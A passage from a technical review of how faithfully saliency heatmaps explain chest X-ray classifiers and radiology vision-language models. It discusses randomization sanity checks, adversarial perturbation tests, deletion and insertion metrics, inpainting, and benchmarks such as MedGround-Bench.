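| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (0.239), fail | 0.230 (0.212), fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 (0.501), fail | 0.324 (0.600), pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435), pass | 0.369 (0.542), pass |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359), pass | 0.234 (0.299), pass |
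| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627), pass | 0.494 (0.564), pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631), fail | 0.723 (0.646), fail |

XRAI located both diseases best but failed on both datasets, probably largely because its segments follow edges in the film. Two maps of the same film therefore share outlines whatever the model's weights are. Those outlines can follow real anatomy and disease, which would also help XRAI with localization.

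Several methods passed or failed by margins too small to mean much. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and guided backpropagation by 0.004, while the plain gradient failed by 0.011, but scores varied by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 from one X-ray to the next. Three methods that failed on pneumothorax passed on pneumonia.

Guided backpropagation passed here after failing in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, partly because the scoring differed. Arun and colleagues judged each method after every layer had been randomized, and guided backpropagation's score fell low enough to pass only at that final step. Grad-CAM's pass is better supported because Chapagai and colleagues later found that it passed a randomization test on both of their architectures.

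XRAI's maps were also the most consistent across networks. Between two separately trained Inception v3 networks, its SSIM was 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia, compared with 0.176 and 0.270 for SmoothGrad, the least repeatable method. Between Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, XRAI's scores dropped to 0.487 and 0.754. But a map that did not depend on the network would be perfectly repeatable, so some of XRAI's consistency may have the same cause as its failure on randomization. On pneumothorax, its maps from the trained network were more similar to those from the randomized network (0.814) than to those from a second trained network (0.643).

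Arun and colleagues set two standards for consistency. The first was an SSIM of 0.5, which is just the midpoint of the scale. The second was the agreement between two separately trained localization networks of the same type, which was 0.976 for U-Net and 0.802 for RetinaNet. Only XRAI's repeatability on pneumonia exceeded the second standard. The U-Net figure probably overstates its consistency, because most of its output is blank and two blank areas match perfectly.

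Every method failed at least one of the four criteria on each dataset. On the pneumonia dataset, XRAI beat the average mask and the 0.5 midpoint but failed the randomization test. Grad-CAM passed that test and beat the midpoint but did worse than the average mask.

### Using a detector instead

Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation network for locating disease. In their data, switching to one would sacrifice little accuracy. Used as a classifier, U-Net reached an AUROC of 0.893 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.889 for Inception v3 and 0.909 for DenseNet-121. RetinaNet reached 0.949 for pneumonia, compared with 0.936 for Inception v3 and 0.927 for DenseNet-121. The main drawback is that radiologists must draw thousands of outlines or boxes for training.

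But a detector's box is the detector's own output and does not explain a separate classifier that runs on the same X-ray. Suppose a hospital displays a U-Net outline next to the probability from the hypothetical pneumothorax classifier that relies on the chest drain. Even if the outline followed the collapsed lung perfectly, the doctor would have no sign that the probability came mostly from the drain.

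Replacing the classifier with the detector removes this mismatch but leaves the detector unexplained. For example, a U-Net could learn to draw an outline at the top of whichever lung has a drain in it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both the weight test and the label test to heatmaps that explain detectors.

### Altering the film so that map and prediction part ways

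Randomizing the weights destroys the classifier, so it tests a heatmap method in general but cannot show whether the maps for one working classifier follow that classifier's predictions. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) made this objection to Arun and colleagues in *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They kept the classifier fixed and instead changed the films' pixel values by amounts too small to notice.

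An optimization program searched for two kinds of change. In the sensitivity test, the change had to reverse the prediction and leave the map as it was. In the robustness test, it had to leave the prediction as it was and pull the map towards a square in the top right corner, where there is usually no disease. Zhang and colleagues summarized both with the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC):

PSC = corr[D(p, p′), D(m, m′)]

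Here p and m are the prediction and map for the original film, and p′ and m′ are those for the altered film. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. A PSC of 1 would mean the map changes most on exactly the films where the prediction changes most, and 0 would mean no relationship between the two changes.

They trained DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 on CheXpert and tested seven heatmap methods on 202 frontal films. The results are averages over five findings, and the ranges cover all methods and both networks:

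| | Change the prediction, keep the map | Change the map, keep the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (0.88 on the original films) | 0.01–0.05 | 0.88 |
| SSIM between new and original map | 0.76–0.88 | 0.32–0.54 |
| PSC | 0.02–0.26 | 0.01–0.13 |

An AUROC near 0 means that the classifier now ranks almost every healthy film above every diseased one. In one example, the probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, while the maps still highlighted mostly the same places. In the robustness test, the new maps resembled the corner square (SSIM of 0.65 to 0.94) more than they resembled the originals. Zhang and colleagues also warn that several methods can agree on such films without any of them being faithful, so a second heatmap does little to verify the first.

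They then tested a commercial vendor's prototype. Without access to its weights, they designed the changes to fool three networks of their own and fed the altered films to the prototype. Its average AUROC on four findings fell by 8.6%, while its maps stayed very similar (SSIM above 0.88). The effect is much smaller than on the networks they could inspect, but it shows that keeping a model's design secret does not fully protect it.

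Two physicians then compared 270 original films with their altered copies and tried to pick out the altered one in each pair, after practising on 150 labelled pairs. The one with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right on 121 pairs (44.8%) and the one with 2 years on 63 (23.3%). Neither beat the roughly 135 correct answers expected from guessing, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that experience helps. The senior reader's score is consistent with guessing. The junior reader's is too low for that, so unless undecided answers counted as wrong, this reader could often see a difference but mistook the original for the altered copy.

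The AUROC and SSIM figures are easier to interpret than the PSC. The PSC is a correlation, so it needs both quantities to vary, but in each test the program kept one of them nearly constant by design, which pushes the PSC towards 0.

A map can also stay the same for a legitimate reason. The small network used earlier to illustrate class activation maps had the map [[4, 1], [1, 0]], a logit of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. If every feature activation halves, the map becomes [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 0]], the logit falls to −0.25 and the probability to 0.44, so the prediction changes from positive to negative. The evidence is in the same places but weaker, and the raw map shows this correctly. Rescaling each map removes this difference. Software rescales maps for display, and comparing them as distributions also requires it. Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore a fair criticism of the maps that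 doctors see, though the colour scale may be partly responsible.

These films show that an unchanged heatmap does not guarantee an unchanged prediction. They don't show how often the two diverge in practice, because the changes to these films were found by a search, and ordinary detector noise doesn't arise that way.

### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the weight test because of the images used. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, a random network's map will probably highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. A correct map for the trained network will highlight it too. The method then fails the test because the two maps match, even though its map for the trained network is correct.

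Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network and only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that nobody should explain a model with a method that ignores it, but they argue that a careful version of the test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between methods.

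Chest films somewhat resemble the digits, since the chest is centred and fills most of the frame. But a pneumothorax is usually on only one side, so a correct map should look different from one that highlights both lungs. Testing on films with a one-sided pneumothorax would answer much of this objection.

SSIM has its own weakness, which *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates mathematically. If a map is pure noise, its covariance with any other map is about 0, and the right-hand factor of the SSIM shrinks to roughly C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is close to 0. A program that printed random dots, ignoring both the X-ray and the network, would therefore appear extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which may explain why plain gradient maps do so well on the test.

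The pass marks that Arun and colleagues used offer some protection, because a noisy method also produces dissimilar maps for different films, which lowers its pass mark. Random dots would therefore score close to their pass mark instead of far below it. The plain gradient looks like such a case on pneumothorax, where it scored 0.250 against a pass mark of 0.239.

Binder and colleagues also object to randomizing from the top down. While the lower layers keep their trained weights, they still determine which parts of the image reach the random layers. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should leave that pixel blank before and after randomization. Strong features also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same number of activations, and one group's activations are at least ten times as large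 as the other's, random weights give the weaker group more influence on a unit with a probability of only about 3%.

Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, the network's scores for 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful heatmap should therefore have changed very little.

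This objection is strongest for the intermediate steps. It is weaker against the final results of Arun and colleagues, who judged each method only after randomizing every layer. It is also consistent with their finding that guided backpropagation passed only at the last step. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a method's maps at all, but that researchers should not use it to rank the methods that pass. They also report that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation beat plain and integrated gradients when the test blurs parts of the image instead of randomizing the network.

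*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the comparison. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and instead measures whether the map becomes more complex once all the weights are random. A map of random dots should fail this version because it is equally complex before and after. In an earlier workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), both changes made the test more reliable.

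Results from one kind of image may not apply to another. In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) applied four similar criteria to classifiers for bone and joint images. XRAI passed the sensitivity test there, as did Grad-CAM, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but again no method met all four criteria.

### Equally accurate networks can use different evidence

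Repeatability and reproducibility rest on the assumption that two networks with similar accuracy should have similar maps. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be true. Their two Inception v3 networks for pneumothorax had AUROCs of 0.889 and 0.907, but one could have relied more on chest drains and the other more on the edge of the lung. Faithful maps would then differ, and a low score would be evidence for the method.

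Retraining a network from different random starting weights can change its heatmaps. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* describes networks trained on CheXpert five times each, with only the starting weights changed. The overlap between their heatmaps and the regions experts marked varied substantially from run to run, and so did their accuracy.

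Consistency still matters to a hospital that updates its classifier. After an update, the heatmap for an old X-ray may highlight a different area even though the predicted probability stays the same. The heatmaps alone cannot show whether the new network uses different evidence or the heatmap method is unstable. To help determine which, the hospital could cover the area each heatmap highlights and measure how far each network's score falls.

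## Testing faithfulness by removing parts of the image

If a heatmap marks what a classifier used, removing the marked areas should lower the classifier's score more than removing other areas of the same size. This test requires no radiologist and no changes to the classifier. However, any region removed from a radiograph has to be replaced with something, and the replacement also affects the score.

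### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two such tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest heatmap value to the lowest.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a constant, such as grey, and run the classifier again.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the score against the share of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

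A small area under the deletion curve means that the classifier's score fell early, which is evidence that the heatmap is faithful. Deletion leaves earlier pixels covered as it removes more, whereas an occlusion map covers only one square at a time. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

The invented pneumothorax classifier described earlier adds 3 to the logit for a chest drain and only 0.5 for a visible lung edge. In this example, a film shows both signs, and removing a sign removes only its contribution to the logit. One heatmap ranks the drain highest, so deletion erases the drain within the first 25% of pixels and reaches the lung edge only between 50% and 75%. A second heatmap ranks the two signs in the opposite order. The random row gives invented averages over many random orderings.

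| Share of film removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain first | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Lung edge first | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Random order | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The area is the spacing between levels (0.25) times the sum of the scores, with the first and last counted at half. For the drain map this gives 0.25 × (0.41 + 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.06) = 0.24. The drain map does best by a wide margin, although a radiologist would reject it, and the plausible map of the lung edge does slightly worse than chance. The random row is essential because some classifiers lose confidence quickly whichever part of the image is removed, which gives every map a small area.

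Deletion and insertion can disagree. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that insertion favours spread-out maps, which bring back more secondary evidence, while deletion favours sharp ones. An explanation method can also miss duplicate evidence. In *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran both tests on a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH films. They built on IBA, a method that adds noise to the network's features and keeps only the regions that suffice for the prediction. If one side of an enlarged heart suffices, IBA can leave out the other. Their variant, Inverse IBA, looks for the features whose removal destroys the prediction, and in their example it marked both sides. It did better than IBA on deletion but overlapped less with radiologists' boxes (average IoU 0.088 versus 0.114).

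### What the replacement does to the score

Blacking out a patch of a chest X-ray produces an image unlike the intact X-rays used to train the network. The network's score may therefore fall because the patch hides evidence or merely because the image contains a black patch.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be on everyday photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the images, and the first network failed because it had never seen images like these.

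Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion because an oval region restored to a plain canvas might look like a balloon. They kept a constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often identify what a small blurred patch contained. On a chest film, a constant fill can look like disease, as it can in an occlusion map.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compares four ways to remove image patches, though on breast MRI rather than chest X-rays. The classifier is a transformer that labels scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Two of the methods fill the patch with black or white values outside the range found in the test scans, a third fills it with the scan's darkest value, and the fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer ignore the patch. The table gives deletion scores, so lower is better. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM both weight attention by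 the gradient of the class score.

| Method | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout ranked first with black patches, Grad-CAM with white patches or the darkest value, and the two tied with attention masking. Their confidence intervals overlap throughout, so the order of these two means little. Each method's margin over random order matters more. Grad-CAM beat random order by only 0.008 with black patches but by 0.176 with attention masking, and HiResCAM went from slightly worse than random with black patches to clearly better with attention masking. Black patches lowered the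 classifier's confidence so fast, wherever they fell, that the test could barely distinguish a heatmap from random order.

The classifier was right on only 57% of 116 test scans, and the size of the effect may differ on radiographs. Convolutional networks such as DenseNet-121 cannot use attention masking, so most chest X-ray studies would have to choose what to fill the removed regions with.

### Retraining on the altered images

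Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the replacement problem with a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). They computed a heatmap for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a network from scratch on the altered images. This network learns that the filled areas carry no information, so a fall in its accuracy is more likely to reflect lost evidence.

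They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as it would have with a good ranking, but with retraining it held until the 75% of features that were uninformative had been removed.

On three photograph datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ordering of pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy maps did much better. One averages the squared maps, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. The experiment required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, which would be a heavy burden for most groups working on chest X-rays.

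Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network may use different evidence from the original. In the drain example, a network retrained on films without drains could learn to use the lung edge instead. Its accuracy might then fall very little, so a map that correctly showed the original network's reliance on drains would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model. They also acknowledge that when several parts of an image carry the same evidence, a good ranking can score poorly until all of those parts are removed.

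The holes can even reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that has to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good heatmap removes the object, but the retrained network can read the answer from the position of the hole. Similarly, blacking out the exact pixels of a chest drain leaves a hole in the shape of a chest drain. If C is the label, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image, the information that x′ carries about the label is

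I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the holes. The third term offsets the second only to the extent that the mask can't be recovered from the altered image. If the holes are filled with a value that occurs nowhere else in the image, the mask is obvious, so the third term is zero and the total includes all the information in the shape of the holes.

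Rong and colleagues therefore proposed remove and debias (ROAD), which replaces the removed pixels with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels and skips retraining. It required up to 99% less computation. Its rankings of explanation methods also depended less on whether removal began with the most or the least important pixels.

However, Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, improved heatmaps' scores on both tests by blurring the maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. The shape of the removed areas probably explains this. Networks retrained on bird photographs were 71% accurate when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% accurate when one random block covering half the image was removed. Neighbouring pixels can make up for scattered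 gaps but not for a missing block, so these tests may favour smooth maps over speckled ones for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

### A random mask outscores Grad-CAM on chest X-rays

In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Brima and Atemkeng (2024) applied a form of insertion to a network that classifies chest films as normal, lung opacity or COVID-19. They started with a fully blurred film, restored the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest, and plotted the predicted probability against the amount of information the film had regained. A larger area under this curve indicates a better heatmap.

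| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.711 |
| Random mask | 0.683 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.639 |
| XRAI | 0.610 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.493 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.491 |

Guided integrated gradients adapts the path from the baseline to the X-ray to reduce noise. ScoreCAM weights feature maps by their effect on the score instead of by gradients. Taken at face value, the table shows that XRAI and Grad-CAM are worse than guessing.

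The measure is the more likely explanation. Methods that highlight scattered pixels mostly rank at the top and those that highlight compact regions at the bottom, which fits insertion's known bias towards spread-out maps. Inserting scattered pixels restores a sparse sample of the whole chest, whereas inserting the Grad-CAM region restores one sharp patch in a blurred image. COVID-19 pneumonia often affects large parts of both lungs, so a sparse sample may be enough to recognize it.

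Brima and Atemkeng's measure of information may also have favored the random mask. An earlier version of the test used the compressed image's file size, which grows quickly when sharp pixels are scattered over a blurred background. Brima and Atemkeng instead used the entropy of the brightness histogram, which depends on how often each shade occurs and not on where the pixels are, so a random mask is not penalized for being scattered.

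Brima and Atemkeng's other results are just as hard to reconcile. On brain MRI, the random mask came first (0.705) and ScoreCAM second (0.579), although ScoreCAM came last on chest films. When they plotted accuracy instead of probability for the chest films, XRAI scored 0.055 and the other methods 0.000. They advise caution with the measure. Their result is weak evidence against Grad-CAM and XRAI, but it does not support them.

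Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues considered two chest X-ray collections for *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) but excluded both. One had too few cases in some classes for a meaningful evaluation, and the scores on the other varied too much.

*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested four measures of faithfulness on decision trees, whose rules anyone can read. The trees were trained on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses, and the explanations came from the trees' own rules. None of the measures gave these explanations a perfect score. One of them, faithfulness correlation, averaged 0.79 out of 1 on black backgrounds, where a black patch creates nothing unusual, but only 0.30 on textured backgrounds. It is debatable exactly what the explanations should have scored, because the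 weight given to each pixel came from a training criterion and may not equal the pixel's effect on a particular image. The drop is still a reason for caution with radiographs, which are full of texture. Nishankar and colleagues likewise found that a stand-in for faithfulness correlation was almost uninformative on their eight networks.

### Filling the hole with realistic tissue

Inpainting software fills a hole in an image with invented content that matches its surroundings. In *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (2020), Lenis, Major and colleagues trained an inpainting network on healthy chest films to replace diseased areas with healthy-looking tissue. They used it to train a second network to locate a small area whose replacement changes the classifier's prediction from tuberculosis to healthy.

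They also checked whether the inpainting itself disturbed the classifier. Painting over healthy tissue should not change the AUROC, which was 0.89 before and 0.88 after. They could not test whether painting over tuberculosis lowered the AUROC, as it should, because the disease was not outlined on the films.

*Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020) reports both checks for mammograms. The AUROC was 0.89 on the original images, 0.88 after inpainting healthy tissue and 0.83 after inpainting the masses. Inpainting the masses lowered the AUROC more, as expected, but if the classifier had relied only on the masses, the AUROC should have fallen to about 0.5. Either the classifier also used other tissue or the inpainting left traces of the masses.

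Realistic filling can change which method looks best. In tests on photographs, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, found that deletion, blurring and average-colour fills often failed to separate real heatmaps from random ones. For convolutional networks, all three ranked SmoothGrad first. They then had an image generator repaint the highlighted area as the classifier's second choice, and counted a success only if the prediction changed to that class. On this test, either Grad-CAM or a related method, FullGrad, came first. They suspect that SmoothGrad had done well because altering the scattered pixels it highlights disrupted the image. Their ranking also agreed better with people's preferences, though that is evidence only of plausibility.

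Generators introduce errors of their own. Cohen and colleagues had to exclude classes that their generator could not draw. They repainted at most half of an image, because the generator often added another object when it repainted more. It also handled isolated pixels badly, so they averaged each map over patches 16 pixels wide, which discards fine detail.

If a drain on a chest film is visible on both sides of the removed area, an inpainting network may continue the tube across it, leaving the shortcut available to the classifier. A network trained only on healthy films may instead replace both a lung edge and the drain beside it with normal lung, making it impossible to tell which one mattered. *Auditing Sybil* (2026), which removes nodules from CT scans to audit a lung cancer model, compares inpainting methods by how closely their output resembles real scans. Resemblance is necessary,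 but a classifier may react to differences too subtle for this comparison to detect, so the check on healthy tissue is still needed.

### Heatmaps for wrong predictions on VinDr-CXR

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, compared DenseNet-121, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and the transformer Swin-B. They produced 1,528 integrated-gradients maps for VinDr-CXR films and checked them against boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed. Even when the predictions were correct, at most 0.153 of the maps' total attribution fell inside the boxes.

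Zain and colleagues describe their study as a faithfulness benchmark, but overlap with boxes measures plausibility. They tested faithfulness more directly by randomizing the weights, and used ablation as a further check. The correlation between the maps before and after randomization was 0.512 for DenseNet-121, 0.263 for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and −0.164 for Swin-B. They count DenseNet-121 as a marginal failure, which is a concern because many chest X-ray studies use it.

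They also audited false positives in which a network predicted the wrong finding on a film that did contain an abnormality. More of the maps' total value fell on the real abnormality than chance would predict, by a pooled difference of 9.8%. A reader would therefore see the real abnormality highlighted beside a wrong label. Such a map may still be faithful, since the network could have used the abnormality and misclassified it. Replacing the abnormality with realistic healthy tissue would help to test this, because the score for the wrong label should fall if the network had used the abnormality.

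Zain and colleagues sorted missed findings into "attentive" misses, where the map highlighted the finding, and "blind" misses, where it did not. Attentive misses made up 51.4% of Swin-B's misses and included every missed cardiomegaly, but an enlarged heart is easy to highlight by chance. Each map explained only the finding that the network ranked highest, which may not be the one it missed. This rule also excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis from the analysis, so the audit cannot show whether a map would reveal reliance on a chest drain.

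## Explanations of vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about a radiograph in text. Its answer can come with a heatmap, as a classifier's score can, or with reasoning written by the model. Either explanation can look convincing even when the answer hardly depends on the radiograph.

### What a heatmap of a written answer explains

A classifier has one logit per finding, so a heatmap has a single number to explain. A vision-language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). The probability of each token depends on the film x, the question q and the tokens already written. For an answer y, the log-probability is therefore a sum:

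log p(y | x, q) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, q, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes a Grad-CAM variant that can produce a heatmap for the whole generated text or for a single word, so a user can ask for the region behind "effusion" separately from the region behind "left". This distinction matters because some words are largely predictable from earlier ones. In "There is a pleural effusion", the word "effusion" is likely after "pleural" whatever the film shows. The earlier choice of "a" instead of "no" determines whether the sentence reports an effusion, and a heatmap for "effusion" alone could miss the evidence behind that choice.

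Many explanation methods need access that companies do not provide for closed models. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients use gradients, and attention rollout uses attention weights. Occlusion and RISE need only repeated queries, but they work best with the probability of the answer. If a service returns only text, the user can see whether the answer changes but not whether it became less likely.

### Whether the answer depends on the film

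If a model would give the same answer for any film, a heatmap of the film cannot explain that answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answers depend on the film, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions based on MIMIC-CXR. The study kept each question fixed and swapped in another patient's film with the opposite label, which should reverse a correct answer. On 452 films with a box drawn by a radiologist, it also blacked out the box or an area of the same size elsewhere, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest.

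| Share of correct answers that changed | Opposite-label film | Marked region covered | Matched region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image-only classifier | 59.5% | 6.3% | 2.8% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. MedGemma-1.5-4B, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B used the film but kept about half of their correct answers when the label was reversed. Neither accuracy nor confidence reveals this. A language model that received no films scored 91.8% on the questions where the finding was always present, and the vision-language models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region.

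The occlusion results are harder to interpret because a low rate of changed answers does not prove that a model ignored the disease. Some films had a second marked region that stayed visible, and a large finding can affect the film outside its marked region. The image-only classifier was the most accurate system on questions about whether a finding was present, yet covering the marked region changed fewer of its answers than of any other system's except LLaVA-Med-7B's.

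Sadanandan and Behzadan compared attention maps with the effect of covering each small patch of the film. On PadChest, a Spanish dataset, the rank correlation was −0.098 for MedGemma-4B and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. On VinDr-CXR, the correlation for MedGemma-4B was +0.061. LLaVA-RAD had a higher correlation on PadChest, +0.137, but it gave the same answer without the film 99.1% of the time, so the film had almost no effect on its answers for the attention maps to reflect. Sadanandan and Behzadan give no such correlation for an ordinary classifier, so it is hard to know what a good map would score. Even so, correlations this weak, with a sign that varies between datasets, give readers no reason to trust the maps.

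### How MedGround-Bench selects its questions

A radiologist's box is a fair target for a faithful heatmap only if the model used what is inside it. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a benchmark, MedGround-Bench, around that condition. They took films with boxes from VinDr-CXR, PadChest-GR and ImaGenome, a dataset that adds anatomical annotations to MIMIC-CXR. For each boxed finding they asked, "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" They then filtered the questions separately for each model:

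1. Keep the question only if the model answers it correctly.
2. Use RadEdit, an image generator for chest films, to repaint the boxed area without the finding. Keep the question only if the answer flips.
3. Repaint everything outside the box instead, once to remove the finding and once to remove any abnormality. Keep the question only if the answer stays the same both times.

The filter ran on six open models: two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two of Gemma 3 and two versions of MedGemma. Each model answered 6,170 questions twice, once directly and once after reasoning step by step. The filter kept 1,880 model-question pairs (5.1%) in direct mode and 2,060 (5.6%) in reasoning mode, 3,940 in all. In direct mode, it kept 19.9% of the ImaGenome questions for MedGemma-4B and 1.4% of the VinDr-CXR questions for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

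Every question concerns a finding that is present, so the correct answer is always yes. A model that always answered yes would therefore pass the first step and fail the second every time. Gemma3-4B came close to this on ImaGenome in reasoning mode, where it answered 92% of the questions correctly but only 4.6% survived the second step. RadEdit may have caused some of these failures, because yes is still the correct answer if an edit leaves traces of the disease.

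If a question passes the filter, that is good evidence that something inside the box affected the model's answer. It may not have been the finding, because the edit may also remove something else, such as a chest drain. The model may also have used areas outside the box, and a map can lose points for marking them. The benchmark excludes wrong answers, and the third step tends to remove cases where the model relied on a shortcut outside the box.

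### Scores for the existing methods

Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods. They kept the top tenth of each heatmap's non-zero values, drew boxes around the connected areas and measured their overlap with the radiologists' boxes. The table gives the average overlap (IoU) in direct mode for eight of the methods.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.392 | 0.077 | 0.227 |
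| Asking the model to name the region, then outlining it with MedSAM | 0.376 | 0.083 | 0.218 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.345 | 0.085 | 0.203 |
| Occlusion | 0.222 | 0.136 | 0.206 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.101 | 0.168 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.117 | 0.094 | 0.131 |
| Asking the model for box coordinates | 0.082 | 0.025 | 0.076 |
| Attention rollout | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.028 |

MedSAM is a program that outlines structures in medical images. Asking the model is also possible with closed models, but it did badly when the model had to supply coordinates.

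Gradient-weighted attention scored highest among existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but it may not have located anything. On all three datasets, its boxes contained at least 99.9% of the area that radiologists had boxed, but most of the area they covered lay outside the radiologists' boxes, so they probably covered nearly the whole film. A box around the whole film has an IoU equal to the share of the film that the radiologist marked, which is large on ImaGenome and small on VinDr-CXR.

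The fixed threshold put some methods at a disadvantage, because the top tenth of a map is too small to match a box covering a third of the film. Xiong and colleagues therefore tuned the threshold for three methods on 144 separate questions. Average IoU rose from 0.140 to 0.253 for the attention of a single head, from 0.132 to 0.264 for integrated gradients and from 0.204 to 0.258 for occlusion. These large gains only brought the three methods to about the same score as gradient-weighted attention, which averages 0.263 when its three scores are weighted by the number of questions. The region that gradient-weighted attention marks is probably a box around the whole film.

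### MedFocus

Xiong and colleagues also propose a method, MedFocus, which covers whole anatomical regions instead of small patches. It uses 11 regions from ImaGenome: the two lungs, the heart, the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and its upper part, and on each side the collarbone, the hilum (where vessels and airways enter the lung) and the angle between diaphragm and ribs. To find these regions on a new film, the software calculates how to shift the brightness pattern of a normal film, whose regions are known, onto the new one. MedSAM then refines the outlines.

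MedFocus blacks out the box around each region c in turn, giving an altered film x_c. It does not ask the model for a new answer. Instead it measures how much less likely each token of the original answer has become:

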